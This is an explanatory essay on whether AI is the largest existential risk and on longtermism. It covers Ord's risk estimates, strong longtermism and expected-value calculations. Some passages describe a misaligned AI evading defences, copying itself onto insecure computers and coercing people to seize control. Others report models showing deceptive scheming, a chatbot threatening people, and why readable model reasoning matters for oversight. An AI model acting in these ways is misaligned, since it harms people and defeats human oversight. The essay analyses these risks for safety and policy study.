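# Is AI the largest existential risk, and do the objections to longtermism weaken the case?

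## Existential risk, longtermism and the claims that connect them

An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently prevent the survivors from reaching the future they might have had. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists hold that artificial intelligence is the largest existential risk of this century, and that reducing that risk is among the most important things anyone can do.

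Longtermists have two main worries about AI, and William MacAskill describes both in his 2022 newspaper essay *The Case for Longtermism*. The first is that people might build systems much more intelligent than themselves and lose control of them. Such systems are usually called misaligned, meaning that their goals or behaviour depart from what their makers intended. The second is that the systems might obey, and whoever commands them might use them to take power and never give it up. Some critics of the longtermist position think the estimates of AI risk are far too high, some reject longtermism, and some do both. A person can reject longtermism and still be very frightened of AI.

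### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorts the possibilities into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, but humanity can recover from it. The term has no universally accepted definition, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks*. Proposed thresholds range from ten thousand deaths to a quarter of the world's population, and 10% is a common choice.

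The Black Death killed roughly a tenth of the people then alive. It was a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors' descendants rebuilt. A world government that used advanced technology to hold power forever, and kept almost everyone in misery, would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody on its way to power. Extinction can also happen without a catastrophe. *Homo sapiens* might evolve, over hundreds of thousands of years, into a different species at least as intelligent and as capable of happiness. Our species would then be extinct, but Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, does not count such a change as a catastrophe in itself. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only in the heat death of the universe. In discussions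 of risk, then, "extinction" is shorthand for a premature end that leaves no comparable successors.

These definitions depend heavily on permanence. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an "endurable" risk, extremely horrible but not existential, since humanity could eventually recover. The permanence requirement makes the definitions awkward to apply to dystopias. Greaves observes that people living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain whether it was permanent, and so whether an existential catastrophe had taken place.

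"Existential risk" can mean either something that could cause an existential catastrophe, as when people call AI an existential risk, or the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period. Probability here means a reasonable degree of belief given the available evidence. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time.

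Some writers, including Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) in a RAND report, use "existential risk" to mean only human extinction. The difference causes confusion when people compare probability estimates. Ord's figure of one in six for the next century is his probability of an existential catastrophe, which includes dystopias and collapses from which civilization never recovers. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats it as a probability of extinction and finds it sixteen times higher than the estimate of a group of skilled forecasters. Some of that gap may exist because Ord and the forecasters answered different questions.

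### Longtermism, weak and strong

MacAskill rests longtermism on three premises: future people matter morally, there could be very many of them, and what we do now can improve their lives.

MacAskill supports the first premise with the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle. If a child later cuts herself on the shards, the wrong is the same whether it happens in a week or in a century. Most people probably agree about the bottle, but the premise also rules out discounting future welfare simply because it is in the future, as economists often do. At a rate of 1.5% a year, one life today would outweigh nearly three million lives a thousand years from now. The second premise, about the number of future people, requires only that humanity might last about as long as other mammal species do. The third premise held MacAskill himself back at first, because it is not obvious that anyone alive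 now can do anything useful for people so distant. He changed his mind because he came to think that a few events in the near future could settle the course of history. He ranks the development of advanced AI first among such events that society neglects.

He draws the fairly modest conclusion that the long-term future is *a* key priority, much as an environmentalist thinks nature is important without thinking it always comes first. He also expects a large overlap between what is good for the long term and what is good for people now, such as cleaner air from moving off fossil fuels or better defences against pandemics.

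Strong longtermism is the much bolder thesis that, in a wide class of decisions, the best options are those that are best for the far future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) apply it to the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or how someone chooses a career. They claim that in these decisions every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does far more good there than in the near future. The far future here means the time from, say, a hundred years after the decision. If a foundation is choosing among a hundred grant proposals, an ordinary longtermist wants it to give serious weight to effects on later centuries. A strong longtermist thinks the foundation can find its best grants by initially considering only those effects, and then use effects over the next hundred years to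 choose among the front-runners.

That is an axiological claim, meaning a claim about which options are best. Greaves and MacAskill also defend a deontic version, about what people ought to do. The step from the axiological version to the deontic one is open to challenge, because common morality often permits people to do less than the best. On most views, a mother does nothing wrong if she spends her savings on her own child's operation, even when the money could do more good elsewhere. Defenders of the step can appeal to the principle that when enough is at stake, such permissions and constraints become insignificant and one ought to do whatever is best. Andreas Mogensen, who calls this the Stakes Principle in *Staking Our Future*, rejects it. Someone who agrees with him could accept all of strong longtermists' claims about value and still deny that anybody has a duty to act on them.

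### Expected value

Arguments about the far future rely on probabilities because nobody knows what will happen in a hundred years. The standard tool is expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the near-term side of their comparison with insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent malaria and save a life for around $4,000. A $100 gift therefore saves 0.025 lives, averaged over many gifts.

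A donor with $4 million could almost certainly save about 1,000 lives by buying bednets. Suppose the same money could instead fund a vaccine project with a 2% chance of saving 100,000 lives and a 98% chance of saving none. The project's expected value is 0.02 × 100,000 + 0.98 × 0 = 2,000 lives. By this measure it is twice as good as the bednets, even though it will very probably save no one.

Many people would take that bet. They might hesitate if the chance fell to one in a trillion and the prize grew to match, even though the expected value would be the same. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for letting a tiny probability of enormous value outweigh a near-certain large benefit. Greaves and MacAskill think their argument would hold without most of its simplifying assumptions, but they concede that the one about very small probabilities may be essential.

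### From Bostrom's papers to *What We Owe the Future*

Philosophers had written about human extinction before, notably Derek Parfit in 1984, but the present debate descends from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which defined existential risk and listed ways it might come about. Bostrom put the routes to sudden extinction in a very rough order of probability, with a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. In 2003 he argued that total utilitarianism, which measures an outcome by its sum of well-being, implies that we should maximise the chance of humanity's eventually settling space. By his 2013 paper he had a rule of thumb, "maxipok", that people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill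 proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, at first for what is now the strong view. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) introduced existential risk to a general readership, with a probability for each major threat, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) did the same for longtermism. Mogensen had already replied to Greaves and MacAskill's argument in 2019, and MacAskill's book drew hostile reviews outside philosophy, among them The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*. Greaves put the philosophical case to a live audience in a talk called *The Case for Longtermism*, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres attacked the movement's politics in lectures and in print. Supporters and critics also work together. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) collect chapters by both in *Essays on Longtermism*, and PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists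 work by Thorstad among the key objections to the view.

### Four claims that people run together

"AI risk should come first" can stand for any of four claims, or for all of them at once:

1. The ranking: AI is the largest existential risk.
2. The level: AI risk is high.
3. The valuation: preventing an existential catastrophe has enormous value, out of all proportion to the lives of the people now living.
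4. The priority: resources should therefore go to AI risk first.

AI could be the largest existential risk and still be a small one. For example, the chance of an existential catastrophe this century might be one in 1,000 from AI, one in 2,000 from engineered pandemics, one in 10,000 from nuclear war, and less from anything else. AI would then be the largest risk, but there would still be a 99.9% chance that it caused no such catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute got broadly similar results from a tournament it ran in 2022 with experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that participants gave AI the highest risk of literal extinction. Yet the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%, according to the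 institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Whether 1% is low depends partly on what one thinks would be lost.

The valuation concerns what would be lost. Bostrom argues in terms of expected value that the loss is so great, counting the people who would otherwise have lived, that even a very small cut in its probability is worth more than most ordinary good works. Greaves points out how much this depends on contested ethics. It follows naturally if the goodness of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is much less clear on a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people wrongs nobody. Longtermism itself doesn't require this valuation of extinction either, because according to PhilPapers, the best thing for the long-term future might be to make later generations happier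 rather than more numerous.

Calling extinction an "existential catastrophe" does not show that it would be very bad. Greaves favours defining an existential catastrophe, roughly, as any event about as bad as premature extinction or worse, and she says explicitly that this picks out very bad events only if extinction is very bad. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe but leaves open whether some might be relatively benign.

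The "therefore" in the priority depends on a further premise about how far each dollar reduces the risk, which the size of the risk does not settle. Suppose the risk from AI is 10% and the risk from engineered pandemics is 1%, but a billion dollars would lower the first by only 0.01 percentage points and the second by 0.1. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, spending the money on pandemics does ten times as much good. The priority would then be false even if the ranking, the level and the valuation were all correct.

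A person can also give priority to reducing AI risk while rejecting the longtermist valuation of future lives. For example, a health minister might hold a person-affecting view and give no weight to whether future generations come into existence. Suppose she believes AI has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, and that a $50 billion programme would cut this to 4%. That one-percentage-point reduction would save 80 million lives in expectation. Saving as many with bednets at $4,000 a life would cost $320 billion, even if the price never rose, so she would fund the AI programme first.

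The minister's reasoning depends heavily on how large she thinks the risk is. If she thought the chance was one in a million, removing the risk would save 8,000 lives in expectation, and bednets could save as many for $32 million. At those odds she could no longer put AI first, though a longtermist who accepts the valuation still could.

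## Why AI is ranked first among existential risks

The claim that AI is the largest existential risk depends on the size of the other risks as well as the risk from AI. The best-known comparison is in Ord's *The Precipice*, which sorts the dangers into natural ones, existing human-made ones such as nuclear war, and ones that new technology is only now making possible. In a 2019 talk, shortly before the book came out, Ord put all the natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century. He judged the existing human-made risks to be about thirty times larger than the natural ones, and the emerging risks about fifty times larger than the existing human-made ones. Most of the total risk came from engineered pandemics, AI and unforeseen dangers.

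### The survival record

*Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries, which limits how large the natural risks can be. If the chance of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 500 per century, the chance of surviving one century would be 499/500, and the chance of surviving 2,000 would be (499/500)^2000, or about 2%. At 1 in 100 per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. At 1 in 10,000, it would be 82%. A low rate therefore explains humanity's survival far better than a high one. The argument also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered, provided they have not been getting worse.

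*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concluded that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The second bound is roughly 1 in 870 per century, and a species facing exactly that risk would have about a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. The genus *Homo* has survived much longer than our own species, and its record gives a probable bound of 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century, which is close to the figure Ord uses.

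An obvious objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If thousands of planets were inhabited and natural disasters wiped out the people on nearly all of them, the survivors on the rest would look back on a long, safe history and wrongly conclude that the risk was low. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) put this objection to Ord in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He answered that if the risk were high, almost everyone who wondered about it would live early in the history of their species, so finding oneself 2,000 centuries in would still be very surprising. Koehler replied that a much younger species might not have been clever enough to wonder, and Ord granted that this complicates the problem. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also found that their bounds fit the extinction rates of other mammals and the typical lifespans of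 other hominin species. These comparisons are reassuring because people can observe other species' extinctions.

The survival record provides almost no evidence that human-made risks are low, because industrial civilisation is only about two centuries old. Even if it had faced a 50% risk per century, it would have had a one-in-four chance of surviving this long. Ord is careful to say that this doesn't show that human-made risks are high.

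### Ord's estimates

These are Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, as he discussed them with Wiblin and colleagues.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
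| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Everything else | roughly 1 in 20 or 1 in 30 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord uses "unaligned" to mean misaligned. The figures are his own rough degrees of belief, and he does not think the evidence in his book compels anyone to share them. They also take into account the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. If humanity mostly kept ignoring the dangers, he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3.

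Ord ranks nuclear war and climate change far below AI, which many people find strange. He thinks both could do enormous harm, but he knows of no route by which either would kill everyone or permanently end civilisation. He puts the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, multiplying a 5% chance of a full-scale war this century by a 2% chance that such a war would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Fallout from even the largest Cold War arsenals could not have caused extinction. The main remaining danger is nuclear winter, in which soot high in the atmosphere cools the Earth and shortens the growing season. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought this could wipe out humanity. The researchers who study it today do not see how it could, and Ord gives their opinion a lot of weight because one would expect them to be the most alarmed. New Zealand, for example, could probably continue farming and fishing,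 though it might not be able to get new microprocessors.

The climate estimate follows the same pattern. Ord had hoped to rule out extinction from climate change but found that he couldn't. A study in *Nature* found that no amount of carbon dioxide could make the oceans boil away, but scientists are less sure about a milder "moist greenhouse" that might still add 40°C. Ord thinks this is very unlikely. He also looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming, in which substantial parts of the Earth stayed habitable. Such warming would be a horrifying disaster, but he could find no mechanism that would make civilisation impossible in those places.

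Neither estimate is zero, mainly because scientists might have missed something. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter.

Engineered pandemics come second on the list because someone might design one to kill. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and these kill their hosts only insofar as killing helps them spread. A weapons programme or a death cult could aim directly at mass killing. Ord thinks that over the whole century more of the risk comes from small groups than from states, because students can soon use techniques that once took a Nobel laureate.

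The 10% estimate for AI is again a product of two guesses. Ord gives a 50% chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity within the century, which he says is also what typical AI experts believe. If they do, he gives a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future, largely because the people trying to align such systems find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. He told Wiblin and colleagues that somebody who said 2% instead of 10% would not be disagreeing with him by much, and should do much the same things about the risk. He may be right about what to do, but at 2% AI would rank below engineered pandemics.

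Ord seems to treat AI differently from the older dangers. He gives nuclear war and climate change lower estimates because nobody knows how they would wipe out humanity, yet nobody has worked out in comparable scientific detail how AI would do it either. Koehler noticed that his estimates are higher for risks with less precedent, and Ord agreed that there is a strong connection. He explained that data can confirm that a well-studied risk is low, but there is little data on AI, and he sees no reason to assume a tiny probability until someone proves it wrong. Anyone who thinks that extraordinary predictions do carry that burden of proof will suspect that AI ranks first partly because people know so little about it. Ord himself says that a small amount of new evidence could change the large, uncertain estimates the most.

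### What sets AI apart

According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe that caused extinction would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they inhabit, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and overcome humanity's ability to learn about the threat and respond. Most disasters would fail to do at least one of these things. Defenders of the ranking think a hostile AI would be unusually likely to succeed, for reasons to do with adaptation, refuge and permanence.

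A misaligned AI that was trying to take control could study people's defences and look for ways round them. If it were more intelligent than its opponents, they might be unable to keep up. A volcano does not change its behaviour when people stockpile food, and a virus can mutate but doesn't study a quarantine to find a way round it. The people behind an engineered pandemic can plan around defences too, but only until they release the pathogen.

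Distance also protects people less from AI than from other catastrophes. People on an island in the southern hemisphere might escape a nuclear winter, and a submarine crew might escape a plague. In the interview by Wiblin and colleagues, Wiblin remarked that a disease has trouble reaching the most isolated people, whereas an AI could spread on purpose. Ord agreed that this makes it easier to see, at least in broad outline, how an AI could affect everyone. An AI would not need robots at first. Stalin and Hitler each started as one person and gained command of a large share of the world's military power by influencing others. Ord imagines an AI copying itself onto millions of badly secured computers, then paying, threatening or enticing people to act for it, until it ran something like a criminal underworld with the power of a state and was almost impossible to eradicate.

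Survivors can rebuild after most catastrophes, but this would be much harder if a more capable opponent remained and wanted to keep control. Humans rather than orangutans run the planet because of what Ord describes as unique cognitive abilities, including the ability to learn and work together. A system that surpassed people in these abilities could keep control of the planet indefinitely.

All of this assumes that an advanced AI would try to take control, which is the most disputed step in the argument and needs separate treatment.

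### Ord's update of February 2024

Four years after *The Precipice*, Ord reassessed the book's four main risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk at an effective altruism conference. He judged that climate risk had gone down, nuclear risk had gone up, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed.

Climate risk fell for two reasons. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the four standard scenarios, the source of many of the direst predictions, and were heading somewhere between the lowest two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had also narrowed its likely range for the warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made both very good and very bad outcomes less likely, and existential risk comes mostly from the very bad ones. Ord attributes the first change to people's actions and the second to the discovery that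 the danger had been smaller all along. He leaves out that the IPCC now expects severe impacts at lower temperatures than it did in 2014, which points towards higher risk.

Nuclear risk rose because Russia had invaded Ukraine and because New START, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States, would expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for nuclear arms reduction work, had withdrawn. Ord thought stockpiles would probably grow again. Growth would matter for his ranking because he had put nuclear war low partly on the grounds that *existing* arsenals offered no known route to extinction.

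Covid had exposed weak institutions, and governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Scientists continued research that makes pathogens more dangerous, much as before. But several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Ord was enthusiastic about cleaner indoor air and sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which can reveal a new pathogen before doctors know what to look for. He also warned that language models such as ChatGPT could help more people learn to make biological weapons.

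He picked out three changes in AI:

- **Language models.** When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents such as AlphaGo, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to beat an opponent. By 2024 they were models trained on vast amounts of human text. Ord said that these were not inherently agents, so the classic scenario of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which his book had relied on, did not directly apply to them. They had also absorbed a great deal about human values, so the problem was no longer how to inform them about ethics but how to make them care. And because they learned from human writing, their abilities might level off near the human range.
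- **Racing.** A contest between specialist laboratories had become one between Microsoft and Google, which Ord thought understood the dangers less well. Microsoft had rushed out a chatbot that produced threats against a journalist and an ethics researcher. Ord did not think it was really seeking revenge, but he worried that commercial pressure would make it harder for laboratories to stop if their systems became too dangerous.
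- **Governance.** The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, leading AI scientists had signed a public warning about extinction, and 28 countries and the EU had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. In 16 months, he said, existential risk from AI had gone from a speculative academic concern to a major topic in world politics.

Racing was bad, governance was good, and language models had both good and bad effects. Ord knew his audience wanted new numbers but gave none, because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. This is reasonable, but it makes AI's first place look less secure. His estimates for AI and engineered pandemics differ by only a factor of three, so a change too small for him to record could still reverse their order.

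### What has changed since the talk

Ord pointed out that language models are not inherently agents, though he allowed that people would probably be able to build powerful agents out of them. He hoped that laboratories might use safer, non-agent systems first. By November 2025, according to the summary of the podcast episode *Toby Ord - Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he was explaining that reinforcement learning had given language models goal-seeking behaviour and even deceptive "scheming". Developers had taken systems that learned from human text and trained them further with a method like the one behind the old game-playing agents. It may still be true that a model trained only to predict text is not an agent, but this is much less reassuring now that companies train their models further.

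Some of the good news still holds. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that also runs a podcast, Ord observes that models can now often answer questions about whether an action would upset someone, or even about advanced moral philosophy. He says it remains a big open question whether that knowledge guides what they do. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that people can also read much of the reasoning current models write out before they answer, an advantage nobody had expected. He thinks research that made this reasoning illegible in exchange for better performance could be among the most harmful ever done.

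In the same conversation, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for "transformative AI", meaning systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the pace of scientific progress. He could not rule out that such systems would arrive within nine months. He thought a runaway explosion in AI abilities probably would not happen, and he called for a moratorium on superintelligence.

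In 2020 Ord gave a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years. His two descriptions of advanced AI do not match exactly, but someone who puts the halfway point at 2038 should give a good deal more than 50% for the century. If the first factor rose to 90% and the second stayed at 20%, the product would be 18% instead of 10%. The second factor may also have changed, in either direction, so nobody should read 18% as Ord's new figure.

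### Does an AI-assisted pandemic count as AI risk?

Suppose a terrorist group uses a language model to design a pathogen, and the pathogen kills everyone. The model did what its users wanted, so the catastrophe does not fit under "unaligned AI". Ord discussed this danger under pandemics in his 2024 talk, but a government regulating AI companies would more naturally see it as an AI risk.

Ord's estimates rank AI first whether AI-assisted pandemics count as AI risk or pandemic risk. Suppose half of the risk from engineered pandemics depends on help from AI. AI leads by 10% to 3.3% if that half counts as pandemic risk, and by about 11.7% to 1.7% if it counts as AI risk. But for someone who accepts Ord's pandemic estimate and puts unaligned AI at 2%, the ranking depends on the classification. Pandemics lead by 3.3% to 2% on the first method, and AI leads by 3.7% to 1.7% on the second. Two people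 could therefore agree on the probability of every disaster but disagree about which risk is largest because they classify AI-assisted pandemics differently.

One solution is to ask how much total existential risk would fall if a given threat did not exist. Ord uses this test for what he calls risk factors, which raise existential risk even if they could not cause a catastrophe themselves. He told Wiblin and colleagues that removing the threat of war between great powers would cut the total by about a tenth, or more than one and a half percentage points. This is far more than his figure for nuclear war alone, because hostile powers cooperate less and build more weapons. For climate change as a risk factor, he guessed between 0.1% and 1%, which some researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think is much too low.

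By this test, an AI-assisted pandemic counts towards both AI and biotechnology, since removing either would have prevented it. The contributions in the table therefore overlap and can add up to more than the total risk. This is not a problem for someone deciding what to work on, but it means the contributions cannot be read as shares of the total. The test can also make AI look less dangerous, because a world without AI would lose whatever help AI might give against other dangers.

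A related worry is that a development looks bigger when we lump more things together, which AI Impacts' *The argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* raises against the claim that AI will matter more than other developments. AI risk does cover several different dangers. In *The Precipice* Ord concentrates on a system seizing control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide in which people hand over more and more power to AI systems. The 2025 podcast episode adds autonomous weapons, power grabs by humans and economic disempowerment. If Ord's 10% were divided equally among four kinds of AI catastrophe, each would stand at 2.5%, below engineered pandemics. That comparison would be unfair unless we also divided pandemics into state weapons, laboratory accidents and terrorism. Still, a single figure for "AI" hides differences that matter for policy, since preventing a rogue system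 from escaping may do nothing about a dictator whose AI obeys him.

### How much of AI's lead depends on disempowerment

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was "not claiming that AI is an extinction risk". He thinks that even an AI that went badly wrong might keep humans alive while using the world for its own ends, since they could be the most interesting thing available to it. That would still be an existential catastrophe, but not extinction.

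His 1 in 10 therefore isn't a chance of extinction alone, and he doesn't say how much of it is extinction. If the whole 3.3% for engineered pandemics were extinction risk, which is the assumption least favorable to AI's ranking, AI would still rank first for extinction only if more than a third of AI catastrophes killed everybody. Ord's remarks don't settle whether that many would. AI's ranking has some independent support, because participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also put it first for literal extinction, though with much lower probabilities than Ord's.

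AI's lead over other existential risks would widen if the ranking counted more kinds of human disempowerment. The computer scientist David Duvenaud argues, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, that humanity could lose control of its future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' instructions. AI systems could make most people economically unnecessary, and governments might gradually have less reason to listen to the public. This outcome could be as permanent as one caused by "unaligned AI", though it falls outside the ordinary sense of that term.

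People will also disagree about whether disempowerment is as bad as extinction. Someone who cares mainly about what humanity could achieve over millions of years may think the two are almost equally bad. But someone who cares only about people alive today might accept all of Ord's probabilities and still rank engineered pandemics above AI, if she thought most AI takeovers would leave those people alive and comfortable.

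## The longtermist case for putting existential risk first

The importance of AI's top ranking depends on how bad an existential catastrophe would be. Longtermists often begin with a comparison from the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, where the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considers three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to think the opposite.

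Parfit counts everything the survivors' descendants might go on to do, as well as the dead. Someone who counted only the dead would disagree with him, because with eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill only 80 million more. But the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If we squeezed that possible history into a day, civilisation so far would take less than a second. This assumes that the survivors of the first war would recover. If they never could, that war would be an existential catastrophe too, and most of the loss would already have happened by the time 99% of people had died.

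A utilitarian would mourn the lost happiness. Parfit points out that people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness could reach the same verdict if they care about science, art and progress towards a just world, because the greatest achievements of these kinds probably lie ahead. He had particular hopes for secular ethics, which he thought few people had seriously studied before about 1960. He rejected the view that only total happiness counts because he thought it led to repugnant conclusions about huge populations with lives barely worth living, but he admitted that he had not found the theory that should replace it.

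### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom estimated the loss in a 2013 paper. If a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there would be about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. On that assumption, cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. If future minds run mostly on computers, his estimate rises to 10^52 lives.

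Greaves and MacAskill use a range of scenarios that they take from the researcher Toby Newberry.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
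| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24. The estimate is so high because the scenarios with the most lives dominate the expected value, even when they are very unlikely. A one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the Milky Way with biological humans would add 10^24 expected lives by itself. They think people should be far from certain that this will never happen. They ask how surprised you would be to learn that our descendants had spread across many solar systems, compared with how surprised you would be to win the lottery.

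They know that many readers will distrust a conclusion that depends on such scenarios, so they repeat their calculations with 10^18 and 10^14 lives. The lowest figure excludes space settlement and digital minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their argument derives the same 10^14 differently, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century. Even 10^14 is more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today.

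### Why the effects might last

A large future gives us no reason to act if our influence on it fades within a few generations. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept that it is true of many decisions. In reply, they look for what they call persistent states, which are conditions the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity has almost no chance of evolving a second time. Humanity's survival is also persistent, though less so, because a species that gets through its present dangers could last a very long time. If something we do now raises the chance of ending up in a better persistent state instead of a worse one, the benefit will not wash out.

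They also argue that even if no current project does this, a society could still fund research into how to influence the far future, or invest its money until a good opportunity appears. A critic who rejects the argument on grounds of intractability would have to be nearly certain that no such opportunity exists and that nobody will ever find one.

### The AI calculation

Greaves and MacAskill's calculation for AI has four steps.

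1. They assume a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next hundred years. This is 1 in 1,000.
2. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. It would therefore lower the overall risk by 1 in 100,000, or 0.001 percentage points.
3. A billion dollars is ten million gifts of $100, so each gift lowers the risk by one in a trillion.
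4. Multiplying by the expected number of future lives gives the value of each gift. It is 100 lives if the future holds 10^14, a million if it holds 10^18, and a trillion if it holds 10^24.

The same method gives much lower figures for other risks. For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the century, which spending $250 billion on health systems would cut by 1%. For asteroids more than ten kilometres across, they assume a 1 in 150 million chance of a collision and a 1% chance that it would cause extinction. They also assume that spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining undetected asteroids would cut this risk by 5%.

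| Use of $100 | 10^14 future lives | 10^18 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

All these results follow from the stated inputs, after rounding. Greaves and MacAskill make one error elsewhere in the paper, when they consider a single donor. They suppose that $10 billion would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000 and conclude that a gift of $10,000 would cut it by one in ten billion. The correct figure is one in a hundred billion. Their figure would be correct for the $1 billion used in the main calculation. The error does not affect the table, but it is slightly relevant to the worry about fanaticism.

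### Which input does the work

AI spending does better than bednets in this calculation because it counts future people. If we counted only the eight billion people now alive, a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk would save an expected 0.008 lives, about a third of what bednets achieve. With 10^14 future lives, AI spending is 4,000 times better than bednets, and it would still match them if the chance of an AI catastrophe were as low as 1 in 4 million. With 10^18 lives, it would match them at 1 in 40 billion.

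A longtermist who accepts these numbers therefore has little reason to care whether the true risk is 10% or 1%. Greaves and MacAskill cite surveys of AI researchers and of participants at a conference on catastrophic risks, both with median estimates of 5%, but they use a figure fifty times lower. Someone who thinks the respondents greatly overestimated the risk could still accept the conclusion.

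The number of future lives multiplies the figures for AI and pandemics equally, so it doesn't explain why AI comes out ahead. Before rounding, AI does about 5,500 times better because its assumed risk is 22 times higher and the assumed cost of cutting that risk by a hundredth is 250 times lower. Most of the advantage comes from this lower cost. The comparison is also unfair to pandemics, as Greaves and MacAskill more or less acknowledge, because the $250 billion would pay for a broad improvement in health care. Work aimed specifically at extinction might be far cheaper. If $1 billion were enough for the same reduction, $100 spent on pandemics would be worth about 4.5 lives on the lowest population estimate, well above the figure for bednets.

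The price of reducing the risk is also the least well supported input. The 0.1% risk is a cautious reading of expert opinion, but the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes is Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate, and they say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide it. This estimate affects the product as much as the risk does. If the money did nothing, spending it would have no value however many people the future held. If it helped companies build dangerous systems sooner, it would do harm, and a larger future population would increase that harm.

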